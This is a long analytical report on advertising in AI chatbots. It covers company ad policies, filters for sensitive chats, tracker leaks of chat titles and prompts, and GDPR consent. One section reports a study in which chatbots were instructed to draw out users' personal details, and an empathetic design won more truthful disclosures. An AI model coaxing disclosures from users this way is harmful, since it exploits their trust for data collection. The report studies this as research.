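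If he asks ChatGPT instead, whether he should see an ad depends mainly on whether diabetes is a "sensitive" health condition, a term OpenAI does not define. He mentions his diabetes only briefly, but the answer depends on it, so it is hard to call the mention a passing reference. The better reading is that OpenAI should show no ad. But his question also looks like a request for recipes, and OpenAI's own example of a suitable ad is one for meal kits or grocery delivery, shown to someone researching recipes.

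Without the mention of diabetes, the message would read, "My husband and I are fasting for Ramadan. What should we eat before dawn?" It would still indicate his religion and sexual orientation, but it would not clearly fall under any of the contexts OpenAI lists as ad-free.

OpenAI's advertiser rules might still stop a halal grocer from advertising a Ramadan hamper there, because they prohibit ads that meaningfully refer to sensitive social issues and list religion as an example. The grocer could argue that an ad for food doesn't take a position on any issue, and OpenAI's wording leaves this unclear. Even if the rules exclude the hamper, an ordinary supermarket could still advertise to the same man.

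| Question about the full message | Meta AI | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Can an ad appear below the answer? | No, according to Meta in 2025 | Probably not, but "sensitive" is undefined |
| Can the diabetes help choose a later ad? | No | No rule against it if ads are personalised |
| Can the fast? | Probably not | Same |
| Can the marriage? | Undecided | Same |
| Can the interest in breakfast? | Probably | Yes, if ads are personalised |
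| Can the message affect his social media feed? | Yes, and no topic is excluded | Not applicable |
| Could a glucose monitor company advertise? | Not addressed in the announcement | Yes, in the United States, with approval |

These answers assume that each company's systems recognise what the message reveals. Whether they do is a matter for testing.

### Google, Microsoft and xAI

Google's position depends on the product. In the version of its Gemini privacy page that ConductAtlas stored in August 2026, Google said that it was not using Gemini chats to show ads and would clearly tell users if that changed. The statement covers ad targeting based on chats about any topic, but it describes current practice, and Google promises only to tell users about a change.

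Google looks likely to bring ads to the Gemini app. In January, a Google advertising executive said there were "no plans" for them. Three months later, the company's chief business officer told investors that ad formats that worked in AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search, could move to Gemini (Android Authority, 2026). By early December, Google DeepMind was recruiting an engineering director to develop ads for Gemini, according to *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni* (Dosi, 2026). The job listing describes matching ads to the context of several messages in a chat, according to *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* (Horne, 2026). Google later made the job title less explicit but kept the description of the advertising work.

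AI Mode already carries ads. In October, Google announced that it was extending them to ten more countries, including India, Canada and Australia, and introducing ads on follow-up questions in the United States (Sood, 2026, *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*). Follow-up questions make a search more like a chat. Someone might ask about Ramadan breakfasts and mention their diabetes only after the first answer suggests food with too much sugar. Google's promise about Gemini chats would not protect that person, because AI Mode is part of Search.

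Microsoft also sells ads in its AI products. PPC Land (2026) reported in January that Microsoft and Google were already earning billions from AI-powered ad placements. Microsoft says it removes sensitive personal data from Copilot chats before training on them, but that promise does not limit advertising.

xAI's position is less clear. Its consumer FAQ on training and deletion dates from May 2025, before Meta and OpenAI announced their ad plans, so it is a poor guide to how xAI would treat sensitive Grok chats in advertising today.

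### Anthropic's decision against ads

Anthropic decided in February 2026 to keep Claude free of ads. Its *Claude is a space to think* rules out sponsored links beside conversations, advertisers' influence on answers, and product placements that users did not ask for. Without ads, Anthropic does not have to decide whether a particular chat is too sensitive for one, a decision Meta and OpenAI have to make constantly.

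Anthropic's first objection to advertising is that people reveal more to a chatbot than to a search engine. It also worries that ads would give an assistant a reason to look for something to sell. If a user mentions trouble sleeping, an assistant without ads can simply explore the likely causes, such as stress or habits. Anthropic argues that even ads kept separate from the answers would encourage a company to maximise the time people spend chatting, when the most useful conversation might be short.

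OpenAI denies making this trade, and says it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and puts users' trust ahead of revenue. Anthropic questions whether such commitments will last, because it expects advertising incentives to expand once a company depends on the income. OpenAI's April change, two months after its first ads, fits that prediction, but it is only one case, and the original rule was arguably too broad.

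Anthropic also has less to lose by refusing ads, because it earns its money from business contracts and paid subscriptions. It concedes that ads users explicitly choose to see might avoid some of its concerns, and that other companies might reasonably decide differently. It has not ruled out revisiting the policy, but promises to be open about its reasons if it does.

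## Do sensitive chats stay out of advertising in practice?

OpenAI's and Meta's rules protect users only if the companies' systems recognise a chat as sensitive. Outsiders can check OpenAI's placement rule more easily, because ChatGPT shows ads directly below the answer.

### Counting ads in ChatGPT

On 23 July 2026, SE Ranking, a company that sells tools for tracking ads and search results, put 50,006 commercial prompts to ChatGPT in the United States, about 2,500 in each of 20 subject areas. Deda (2026), in *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*, reports that 12,974 of the prompts (25.94%) returned an ad. In healthcare the rate was 28.69%, more than ten times the rate SE Ranking had found in Google's AI Mode three weeks earlier.

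The data can't establish that this breached OpenAI's original rule against ads near health topics, though it looks like a breach. SE Ranking tested shopping queries that it had originally chosen because they triggered text ads on Google. It hasn't published the list, as Search Engine Journal points out, so nobody can check whether any of the healthcare prompts were personal. A query like "best dental insurance for seniors" would presumably count as healthcare, but it discloses no illness, and OpenAI's rule has allowed ads beside such questions since April.

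The healthcare rate in the test was slightly above the average, which suggests that OpenAI no longer avoids health as a subject. That fits the company's current policy.

Low rates are just as hard to interpret. Prompts about relationships returned an ad only 12.76% of the time, possibly because of a filter for sensitive topics. But the rates for travel (14.96%) and education (14.18%) were almost as low, and few people would call a hotel search sensitive. OpenAI also bans ads for dating apps, so it may have had few relevant ads to show alongside relationship prompts.

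About half of the ads on relationship prompts were no closer in meaning to the prompt than an ad picked at random. For example, a question about dating apps for serious relationships was shown with an ad for a clothing retailer. An ad can therefore appear beside a delicate subject that its advertiser didn't choose. Advertisers can't see which conversations carried their ads, so they are unlikely to notice.

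How often ads appear depends heavily on the choice of prompts. Evertune's *Some brands are way ahead in ChatGPT advertising* reports ads in 72% of responses to prompts with phrases like "best deals" or "under $300". Evertune and SE Ranking both sell services to marketers, and neither set out to test OpenAI's safeguards.

A few screenshots of sensitive chats without ads are weak evidence of a filter, because the same prompt can return an ad in one session and none in the next. A proper test would compare pairs of prompts, such as the question about breakfast before dawn with and without the mention of diabetes, and repeat each prompt many times. Suppose the version without diabetes returns an ad 26% of the time. Even with no filter, a tester who tried the diabetes version five times would have a 22% chance of seeing no ads, and one who tried it ten times would have a 5% chance.

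Meta's exclusion is harder to test because the ad appears later, in a feed that also reflects Meta's other data about the user. If the man with diabetes saw an ad for a glucose monitor on Instagram the day after asking Meta AI about breakfast, the cause might be the chat, data from a pharmacy's website or chance. A researcher would need to record the ads shown to many pairs of accounts for days or weeks, with the accounts in each pair differing only in one conversation.

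### Who sees the ads

*The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, an August 2026 academic study by Lurie, Encarnación, Friedler and Metaxa, used 91 simulated accounts to represent people of different incomes, races and ethnicities. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, the researchers used 335 prompts in more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers. That is about one ad per 35 conversations, far below SE Ranking's rate.

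Accounts with lower incomes were more likely to receive ads. The odds of seeing one fell by about 2% for each additional $1,000 of median household income. That compounds to a drop of about 18% over $10,000 and roughly 64% over $50,000, though the last figure is sensitive to rounding.

The researchers could not tell why this happened. The accounts had neighbourhood-level characteristics, and ChatGPT's ad system can use general location, so advertisers may have been more interested in some areas than others. The conversations may also have differed. The study found no statistically significant relationship between race and ads, but the sample was too small to rule one out.

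Income is not a special category under the GDPR, and a difference in how many ads people see does not breach OpenAI's placement rule. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examines who sees ads, not whether ads appear beside sensitive conversations. It does show that ads can reach groups of people unequally, though nobody has shown that the company intended this.

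### What a small error rate means

*OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, asks how a language model could reliably pick out sensitive topics among billions of personal questions. A model probably can't do this perfectly, and as with training filters, even a small error rate means many mistakes at this scale.

Suppose people have a million chats, of which 5%, or 50,000, are sensitive. A filter that catches 95% of these misses 2,500. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the other 950,000, it blocks ads in 19,000 non-sensitive chats.

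| | Filter blocks ads | Filter allows ads | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive chats | 47,500 | 2,500 | 50,000 |
| Harmless chats | 19,000 | 931,000 | 950,000 |

These numbers are invented, because neither OpenAI nor Meta gives error rates in its published rules. Of the 2,500 missed chats, about 650 would carry an ad at SE Ranking's rate and about 70 at the academic study's.

The company can usually catch more sensitive chats by making the filter more cautious. It might catch 99% and miss only 500, but also block, say, 10% of the harmless chats, or 95,000. At SE Ranking's rate, the company would then lose about 25,000 ads from harmless chats, compared with about 5,000 before. An overly strict filter reduces the company's revenue, but most of the harm from a lax one falls on users, and outsiders can't see how strict the company has made it.

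An average error rate also doesn't show which chats the filter misses. A message that begins "I have HIV" is easy to recognise, but the filter is more likely to miss a sensitive fact that someone implies or mentions in passing, like the man's marriage to another man. People whose sensitive details come up that way would get less protection than you would expect from the 95% figure.

People also disagree about what is sensitive. In Dash and colleagues' study, GPT-4o and human annotators often disagreed about which memory entries were sensitive. Newer models may do better, but a company can't measure its filter's errors until it has decided what counts as sensitive.

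### How a trait gets past the filter

Even a filter that recognised every religious conversation could miss proxies for religion. A proxy is information that isn't sensitive by itself but often goes together with something that is. For example, a system could file an interest in halal food under food rather than religion.

Suppose 1% of a million users are Muslim. If half of the Muslims and 0.2% of everyone else ask about halal food often enough for an ad system to record the interest, it would label 5,000 Muslims and 1,980 other people. A user with this label would have a 72% chance of being Muslim, compared with 1% for a user picked at random. An advertiser who chose the label would reach a mostly Muslim audience, even though no one had recorded their religion.

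Proxies are also stronger in combination. Asking about dates, being awake at 4 a.m. during Ramadan and shopping for Eid presents are each weaker evidence than an interest in halal food, but together they leave little doubt that someone is Muslim. Nobody has to select these proxies deliberately. If people who click on an ad for a Ramadan hamper tend to have these habits, a system that learns from clicks will start showing the ad to others who share them.

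Location can work the same way, as *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) showed. Meta tells advertisers the age, gender and region of the people who saw an ad, but not their race. The study used North Carolina voter records to build an audience that included only Black voters from some regions and only white voters from the others, so Meta's report on regions revealed the race of the people who had seen the ad. The study did this to audit Meta for discrimination, but an advertiser with a suitable list could probably copy the method.

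A company could remove the most obvious proxies, such as halal food, from its ad system, but it would lose some harmless restaurant ads, and weaker proxies would remain. Finding those would require checking whether particular ads reach mainly Muslims, and therefore knowing or guessing who is Muslim. Keeping less information is more practical. If the system uses only the current chat and doesn't retain it, it can't infer a user's religion from months of recipe requests, though a single message can still reveal it.

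### Leaks through other companies' code

A chatbot company's rules on ads cover the information the company itself uses. Its website may also run trackers, which are pieces of code from other companies that collect data about each visit. On a news site, a tracker typically sends the page's address and its title, such as "Ten winter soups".

Many chatbots automatically give each conversation a title and use it as the page title. The man's conversation might be titled "Ramadan meals with diabetes". If a tracker sends this title to another company in the usual way, that company learns about his illness and his probable religion.

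Three research teams measured such leaks in 2026. Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Conversations*, typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 popular chatbots and recorded the data that left the browser. They searched that data for the question, the answer, the link to the chat and the test user's details, including compressed or scrambled copies.

In *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues examined nine well-known services and the Android apps that eight of them offer. The study, led from the IMDEA Networks research institute in Madrid, tested different cookie settings and subscription plans. Every service used at least one outside advertising or tracking company, and the researchers counted 44 outside organisations in all.

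The largest study, *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026), covered 25 general chatbots and 17 for education, health or legal questions. The researchers ran their tests in May from the eastern United States. They asked the general chatbots about the weather and about finding a dentist, and asked the specialised ones more delicate questions, such as ones about anxiety medication or immigration status.

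| Study | Tested | What reached outside companies | Company responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jazlan and colleagues | 20 websites | Chat links or identifiers from 15; parts of the questions and answers from 3 | None reported |
| Oliveira and colleagues | 9 websites, 8 Android apps | Chat links, titles, prompts or screenshots from 6 websites and 3 apps | Team notified providers and data protection authorities |
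| Bekos and colleagues | 42 websites | Titles from 21; complete prompts from 9 | 2 removed trackers during the study; 1 fixed the leak; 6 acknowledged or forwarded the report |

### How the text gets out

Bekos and colleagues used a modified browser that logs each step a page's code takes, so they could see how trackers obtained the text. Most trackers read the page title, as they would on any website. You.com put the user's whole prompt into the page address, and Google's ad code collected it from there.

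Microsoft Clarity, a session replay tool, collects much more. It records what a page displays so that the site's owner can watch how people use it, and on a chatbot's website that includes the conversation. On two services, Clarity captured the prompt from the text box before the chat had a title. Jazlan and colleagues found that Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn sent Clarity the question about a pregnancy test along with readable parts of the answer. All three companies' privacy policies named some outside recipients but not Clarity.

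A test that sends one prompt and stops, like Jazlan's, can miss leaks that happen when a user returns to an earlier chat. In a follow-up on nine general chatbots, Bekos's team found that six leaked a title or prompt when the user sent a message, but all nine leaked the title when the user went back to an earlier chat.

A link to a chat usually reveals less than the chat's title because it contains only a random code. But Oliveira and colleagues found that several providers had chat links that anyone could open, so a tracker that received one could access the entire conversation.

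### Whose chat it was

Companies that receive a chat title such as "Ramadan meals with diabetes" can often tell whose chat it is, which makes the leak more harmful. Of the 13 general chatbots in Bekos and colleagues' study that leaked titles or prompts, 11 also sent the user's email address to a tracker. In eight cases the same company received both the address and the leaked chat text, and in six of those the researchers saw an identifier that linked the two.

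The specialised chatbots were worse in this respect. Eight leaked conversation titles, and all eight also sent out the user's email address. For seven of them, the same company received both. AI Lawyer, a legal assistant, sent the title and the address to Meta and to TikTok's owner ByteDance in a single request. The health chatbots sent the least data overall, but the one that leaked an email address sent it as plain text.

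Many of the other services hashed the address first, which means they converted it into a string of characters. This protects users less than it seems to, because the same address always produces the same string. A company that already knows the man's email address can hash it too and look for a match.

The best-known chatbots did better, but they still sent some user data to other companies. In May, ChatGPT sent conversation titles to Meta and users' email addresses to Google, so neither company received both in the test. Grok sent titles to Google but sent no email addresses to trackers. Both chatbots had dropped the trackers when the researchers checked again. According to Jazlan and colleagues, Claude sent users' names and email addresses to Intercom, which runs its customer support window. Intercom also received the page title, which contained a keyword from the question. Unlike the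 three services that omitted Clarity, Anthropic listed many of its outside recipients and the data they receive.

### How far to trust these numbers

All three studies found that leaks are common, using different methods, so the general finding is solid. The results for individual companies are less certain. For example, Jazlan's team saw SeaArt send conversation text to Clarity, but SeaArt is not among the 21 leaking chatbots in Bekos's study. SeaArt may have changed its website between the tests. Jazlan's team also unpacked compressed data before searching it, which may have revealed text that a simpler search would miss.

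Bekos's team accepted all cookies and tested only from the United States. Oliveira and colleagues found that some trackers start only after a user accepts non-essential cookies, so someone who refuses them may expose less data. The two larger studies also left out mobile apps, which many people use instead of the website.

Private chats helped in Jazlan's tests. Seven of the 20 chatbots offered them, and none of the seven exposed the user's identity or any content to an outside company during a private chat. Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn, the three that sent whole passages of conversation to Clarity, did not offer private chats. The researchers started recording only after the private chat had begun, so trackers could already have collected the user's details from the ordinary page before it.

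Companies can fix these leaks fairly easily. TheLawGPT did so by changing one tracker's settings after Bekos's team reported the problem. A chatbot can also give the page a neutral title, such as "Chat", and show the real title only in its menu. However, a session replay tool would still record the menu unless the company masked it.

### Sent to a tracker, or used for an ad?

None of the three studies shows that anyone received an ad because of a leaked chat. Recording a browser's traffic reveals what data a company receives, but not whether the company stores it, adds it to a profile or deletes it. A leak can still be unlawful under Article 9 of the GDPR or American wiretap laws, even if it never leads to an ad.

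The likelihood of advertising use depends on who receives the data. Intercom, which provides customer support software, has no obvious reason to sell ads based on a question about pregnancy. Meta's tracking code and Google's DoubleClick exist largely to target ads and measure their results, so a page title that reaches them is much more likely to affect advertising. Bekos and colleagues also found that several chatbots' privacy notices denied selling or sharing user data for targeted ads while advertising and analytics code on their sites collected details of conversations. They suspect the companies installed ordinary web tools without considering what a page title contains on a chatbot's site.

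Chatbots that act as agents can also pass personal details to outside services. To order groceries for the man, an agent might tell a service that he needs halal food suitable for a diabetic. *Ads for Agents* (2026) found more than 100,000 publicly reachable servers that offer tools to AI agents. Only a few of those it tested returned ads, which were mostly links that earn the operator a commission and varied with the subject of the request. The study used artificial requests and did not test whether these servers ask for more personal information than they need, pass it on or use it to choose ads.

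## What can a user's consent settle, and what can it not?

A user who clicks "Accept" on a chatbot's cookie banner, as Bekos and colleagues did in their tests, formally agrees to the tracking that follows. Whether that consent is legally valid depends on what the user understood and could have refused.

Under the GDPR, consent is valid only if it is:

- freely given, so that people can refuse without suffering for it
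- specific to a defined purpose
- informed, which means knowing at least who the controller is and what the purposes are
- unambiguous, meaning that the person makes a statement or takes a clear action
- as easy to withdraw as to give

The EDPB's *Opinion 08/2024 on Valid Consent in the Context of Consent or Pay* (2024) explains how to apply these conditions. To judge whether people consented freely, the Board asks whether refusing would harm them, whether the company has much more power than they do, whether they had to agree in order to use the service, and whether they could accept one purpose and decline another. Consent given through a single button that covers training, ads and audience measurement is therefore not freely given.

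For special category data, consent must also be explicit and name the kind of data. Switching on "Personalise ads" might count as ordinary consent, but explicit consent would need something like a tick box beside the statement "I agree that OpenAI may use what I write about my health and religion to choose ads for me".

### Four ways of asking, or not asking

ChatGPT trains on users' conversations by default, and opting out on the website takes four steps, which are listed in Engadget's *ChatGPT*, a guide to the free version. The CJEU ruled in *Planet49* (2019) that a pre-ticked box is not valid consent, as the National Law Review's *EDPB Issues Updated Consent Guidelines While German Federal Supreme Court Follows* recounts. A switch that is already on when the user arrives is hard to distinguish from a pre-ticked box. OpenAI relies on legitimate interest instead of consent for training,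 but that does not provide the explicit consent required for data about the man's diabetes.

Since December 2025, Meta has used conversations with its AI to personalise ads in most countries, and people can avoid this only by not using Meta AI. An announcement can inform users, but consent has to come from the users themselves. Under *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, users must be able to refuse processing that the service doesn't need without giving up the service altogether. This weakens any argument by Meta that people who keep chatting after the notice have made a choice. Meta left the EU out of the policy, so no European authority has had to apply that test to it.

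**Fewer messages for people who refuse ads.** Under "consent or pay", a platform lets people in only if they accept behavioural ads, which are based on tracking what they do, or pay a fee. In its opinion on this model, the EDPB says that large platforms offering only those two options will not obtain valid consent in most cases. It recommends adding a free version without behavioural ads, for example one with contextual ads.

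ChatGPT's European users already have something close to that, because they can use the free plan with generic ads. When OpenAI starts asking for consent to personalised ads, the man could refuse without losing any messages, so his consent could be freely given in this respect.

His position is worse if he doesn't want ads based on his question about breakfast, because even generic ads use the current chat. OpenAI offers him a free plan without ads, but it allows fewer messages and lacks some tools, such as image generation and deep research. The Go plan, which costs $8 a month, still has ads, so he would have to buy a more expensive plan to keep those tools without ads.

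The EDPB accepts a reduced version of a service as equivalent only if the reduction follows directly from not being able to use the data. Image generation doesn't depend on using his data for advertising. If OpenAI relied on his consent to use information about the fast for generic ads, what he loses by refusing would count against the company.

OpenAI argues that ads pay for the infrastructure that keeps free access fast and reliable. This is a fair reason to charge for an ad-free service, and the EDPB agrees that companies don't have to offer everything free. But the man would still weigh his privacy against the number of questions he can ask, and people with less money would feel more pressure to give up privacy.

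The pressure on the user to consent also depends on how easily he could leave. The EDPB worries about social networks because users can't take their friends with them. That matters little for a chatbot, but a long chat history and saved memories are hard to move. The EDPB also urges particular caution when a service builds a large user base for free and introduces the choice later. This concern may apply to ChatGPT, which had no ads for its first three years.

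The EDPB's opinion on consent-or-pay remains disputed. Access Now's *Six years of the GDPR priced out of privacy* calls the model coercive. Alliance Digitale's *Position Paper on the EDPB's ongoing work on ‘Consent or Pay’ Models* (2024) defends the advertising industry and objects that the Board treats personalised ads as inherently illegal. That overstates the opinion, which accepts such ads where people have a genuine alternative. The group's point about scope is stronger, because the opinion applies to "large online platforms", a term the GDPR doesn't contain.

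Meta tried to have the opinion annulled, but in *Meta Platforms Ireland Ltd v European Data Protection Board* (2025), the General Court dismissed the case because the opinion was not an act that Meta could challenge. In *Meta v EDPB and what really needs to change in the GDPR*, Barczentewicz accuses the Board of acting like an unaccountable legislator, but also quotes the court's milder reading, that the opinion calls for "in-depth consideration" of pay-or-consent models. Companies can therefore still argue their own case. *Pay or Consent Models in Europe* asks whether the rule should vary with the imbalance of power, which could mean a lighter rule for a small chatbot company than for OpenAI.

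OpenAI plans to ask users a separate question before it personalises ads, according to Pogorelec. This opt-in is the best of the four designs because the user has to act and loses nothing by refusing. Its validity will depend on the wording. The EDPB says a company may not describe only the advantages, so consent would be invalid if the request mentioned "more relevant ads" but not profiling. The request would also have to name health and religion to cover the man's diabetes and religion.

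When the ads arrived in Europe, Notebookcheck wrote that there was "nothing to consent to yet", because the ads were not personalised. That is right for ordinary chats, but if OpenAI uses the man's fast to choose an ad, there is something for him to consent to.

### What even a perfect question can't cover

Even if OpenAI wrote an ideal consent request and the man read every word before agreeing, his husband would not have consented. Privacy researchers call this interdependent privacy. Zhan and colleagues saw it in their experiment, where participants revealed details about friends and relatives.

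The company could hardly solve the problem by asking the husband for his consent, because it would have to identify him, contact him and reveal what his partner had typed. If a woman had asked a chatbot how to leave a violent husband, contacting him could put her in danger.

The man also can't foresee what a company will infer from his chats. He can imagine an ad for a glucose monitor, but he is much less likely to realise that hundreds of recipe requests, late-night questions and complaints about work could together suggest his income, his mood or the state of his marriage. GPT-5.4 correctly guessed a third of a simulated person's profile from one conversation. If the company keeps the chats, it can't tell him exactly what he is agreeing to, because a later model may infer more from the same text.

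A narrower request, such as "May we use your questions about food from the past 30 days to choose grocery ads?", would help because it is easy to understand. But permission this narrow is worth less to an advertiser than general permission to use everything, so companies have little reason to ask for it.

Withdrawing consent works reasonably well for advertising but does much less for training, because a company can't reliably remove one person's messages from a trained model without retraining it. Under the GDPR, withdrawal also doesn't make earlier processing unlawful. A company could explain in its consent request that training is hard to undo, and wait a month before training so that people have time to change their minds.

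### When the chatbot draws people out

Consent rules mostly assume that people decide what to disclose and that the company then asks how it may use that information. Zhan and colleagues tested what happens when the chatbot influences what people disclose. They combined three open models with four sets of instructions to make 12 chatbots, and 40 to 45 people talked to each one about topics of their choice.

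They built two more versions besides the ordinary chatbot and the empathetic, "reciprocal" one. The direct version simply asked for personal details, and the "user-benefits" version was told to give a useful answer first. A language model then counted the personal details in each conversation, using a list of 103 categories.

The direct and user-benefits versions collected the most personal details, with no significant difference between them. The reciprocal version collected fewer than either, and the ordinary chatbot collected almost none. Most of the details were mundane. Age, hobbies and country came up most often, and health and income less often.

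Participants were more truthful with the friendly, reciprocal version than with the direct and user-benefits versions. The researchers checked chats against the recruitment platform's records and looked for obvious fakes, and found 40 people who had given false details. Of these, 33 had used the direct or user-benefits versions, four the reciprocal one and three the ordinary chatbot. Participants trusted the reciprocal version as much as the ordinary chatbot, and none reported discomfort with it. One person said of a blunter version, "I felt like I was being interrogated."

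The team also tried a plain form that offered people a more personalised chat in return for personal data. Only 24% disclosed anything on it, compared with over 90% of those who talked to the prying chatbots. People who had just opened a chat may not yet have seen the point of the form, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of conversation, but the gap is very large.

A consent screen is much more like the form than the conversation. Someone may agree to "use of chat content" expecting to ask about recipes, then tell a sympathetic chatbot about their marriage an hour later. The study's participants had also consented without knowing its full purpose, but the researchers explained it afterwards and let them withdraw their data, which ordinary chatbot users can't expect.

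The experiment also raises a problem with asking for consent inside a chat. A question such as "Shall I remember that you have diabetes?" is specific and timely, but a user whom the chatbot has just comforted may say "yes" when they would have said "no" on a neutral screen. The EDPB says companies must not use deceptive designs to obtain consent. A sensible precaution would be to show the question in fixed wording, outside the chatbot's control, with "no" as prominent as "yes".

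### Contextual integrity

According to Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, published in 2004, each setting in which people share information has norms about where that information should go, and a flow of information violates privacy if it breaks those norms. For example, a patient expects a doctor to share a diagnosis with a specialist but not with the patient's employer, even if nobody has signed a form saying so.

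The theory describes any flow by five features. The man's disclosure looks like this if he makes it to a doctor, and if a chatbot company uses it to choose an ad:

| Feature | Telling a doctor | Choosing an ad from a chat |
|---|---|---|
| Type of information | Diabetes, fast, marriage | The same |
| Subject | Both men | Both men |
| Sender | The man | The chatbot service |
| Recipient | The doctor | The company's ad system |
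| Transmission principle (the terms of the flow) | In confidence, for treatment | For an advertiser's payment |

This account deals with information about the husband better than consent does. People routinely mention relatives when they ask for medical advice, and medical norms allow this as long as the doctor keeps the information confidential. The same reasoning would allow a chatbot to use what the man says about his husband's fast to plan their breakfast, but would not allow an advertiser to benefit from it.

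It is hard to decide which norms apply, because a chatbot can resemble a doctor, a friend, a search engine or a private notebook within a single conversation. The norms for chatbots are also still forming, and companies help to shape them. If ads below medical answers become normal, people will come to expect them, and a theory based on expectations may give little reason to object to them.

### What users say they would accept

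*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used contextual integrity to design a survey of 300 American adults who used ChatGPT at least monthly. The sample had more men, Democrats and college graduates than the US population. Respondents considered chatbot conversations more sensitive than emails but less sensitive than phone calls, and 82% rated them sensitive or highly sensitive. Even so, 47% had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT, and 9% religion.

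The researchers also asked what people would let a chatbot access in return for better answers or a premium plan worth $200 a month. On their scale, 0 is strong disagreement, 50 is neutral and 100 is strong agreement:

| Access to | For more personalised answers | For the $200 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot history | 62.9 | 61.1 |
| Search history | 34.9 | 36.8 |
| Device | 21.4 | 26.7 |
| Email | 16.6 | 24.7 |

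According to the paper's abstract, respondents "uniformly rejected" such trades, but on average they were willing to share their chat history, though they refused access to their email, search history and devices. They were roughly neutral about using their chat history to improve product recommendations (46.9) and opposed to using it to make their social media posts more popular (26.6). These results fit contextual integrity well, since people were most willing to let chats improve later chats.

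Another part of the survey fits the theory less well. Each person judged 30 short scenarios in which ChatGPT conversations went to a hospital, a technology company or some other recipient, for purposes that included research and advertising. Neither the recipient nor the purpose had a detectable effect on how appropriate people found the sharing. They may object to all such sharing. But half of them finished the entire survey in under 18 minutes, at most 35 seconds per scenario, so skimming may also explain the result.

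People cared whether they were told about the collection. Scenarios in which nobody had told them scored about 4 points lower on a 100-point scale than those in which someone had asked for their consent. Scenarios in which they were told but not asked scored only 0.4 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Tran and colleagues conclude that being asked in advance was one of the most important factors, but their figures support only the importance of being told. Even when consent was requested, the data was anonymous and identifiers were removed, sharing all of someone's chats with a hospital scored only about 41.

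This is weaker evidence against consent than it appears, because respondents read that someone had asked the person for consent, but not whether the person had agreed. They could reasonably have imagined saying no and being ignored.

### Why keep consent at all?

The best reason to let users decide is that they want different things. The average willingness to share chat history was 62.9, but answers varied widely (standard deviation 27). A person with a rare disease may be glad to help train a model that doctors and other patients will use. A man with diabetes might like to hear about a new glucose monitor, and OpenAI argues that ads can be particularly useful to people who are comparing options. A rule that forbids these uses for everyone would prevent them even for people who understand and want them.

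That defence is persuasive when the information concerns only the person who agrees, the use is easy to picture and the person can stop it later. It therefore covers letting ChatGPT remember one's own diabetes, but not training on the Ramadan message, because the message also concerns the husband and the training can't be reliably undone.

### Alternatives to consent

Outright bans protect people who never had a chance to consent. The EU's ban on profiling with special category data for ads on online platforms would cover the husband's religion as well as the writer's, and neither man would need to understand how profiling works. The main objection is that a ban also keeps people from choosing what it forbids, even if they want it. This objection is weaker for advertising than for most other uses of the data, because someone who wants a glucose monitor can ask the chatbot about one.

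Lawmakers could instead give chatbot companies duties like those of doctors and lawyers. A duty of confidentiality would stop a company from passing on what users tell it, and could cover what they say about other people. A duty of loyalty would stop it from using users' disclosures against their interests. For example, it couldn't show a casino ad to someone who had described a gambling addiction, even if that person had agreed to personalised ads.

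The main objection to a duty of loyalty is that it is vague, especially for a company that also earns money from advertisers. A court might easily condemn the casino ad but struggle with the ad for the halal grocer's hamper, which the man might want. The company would also owe the duty to the user, whose interests can conflict with those of a spouse or friend mentioned in the chat.

Processing on the user's device avoids much of the problem. If a model on the man's phone answered his question and sent nothing out, the company would have no message to train on, show to a reviewer or use for ads. This would also protect his husband from the company, without anyone's consent. Meta is aiming for something similar with a planned version of Muse that it says it won't be able to see into.

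The drawback is that a phone can't run the largest models, and a weaker one may give worse advice, which matters when someone with newly diagnosed diabetes wants to fast safely. A phone could handle simple questions and send harder ones to a server, but the questions people most want to keep private, such as those about illness or a failing marriage, are often hard.
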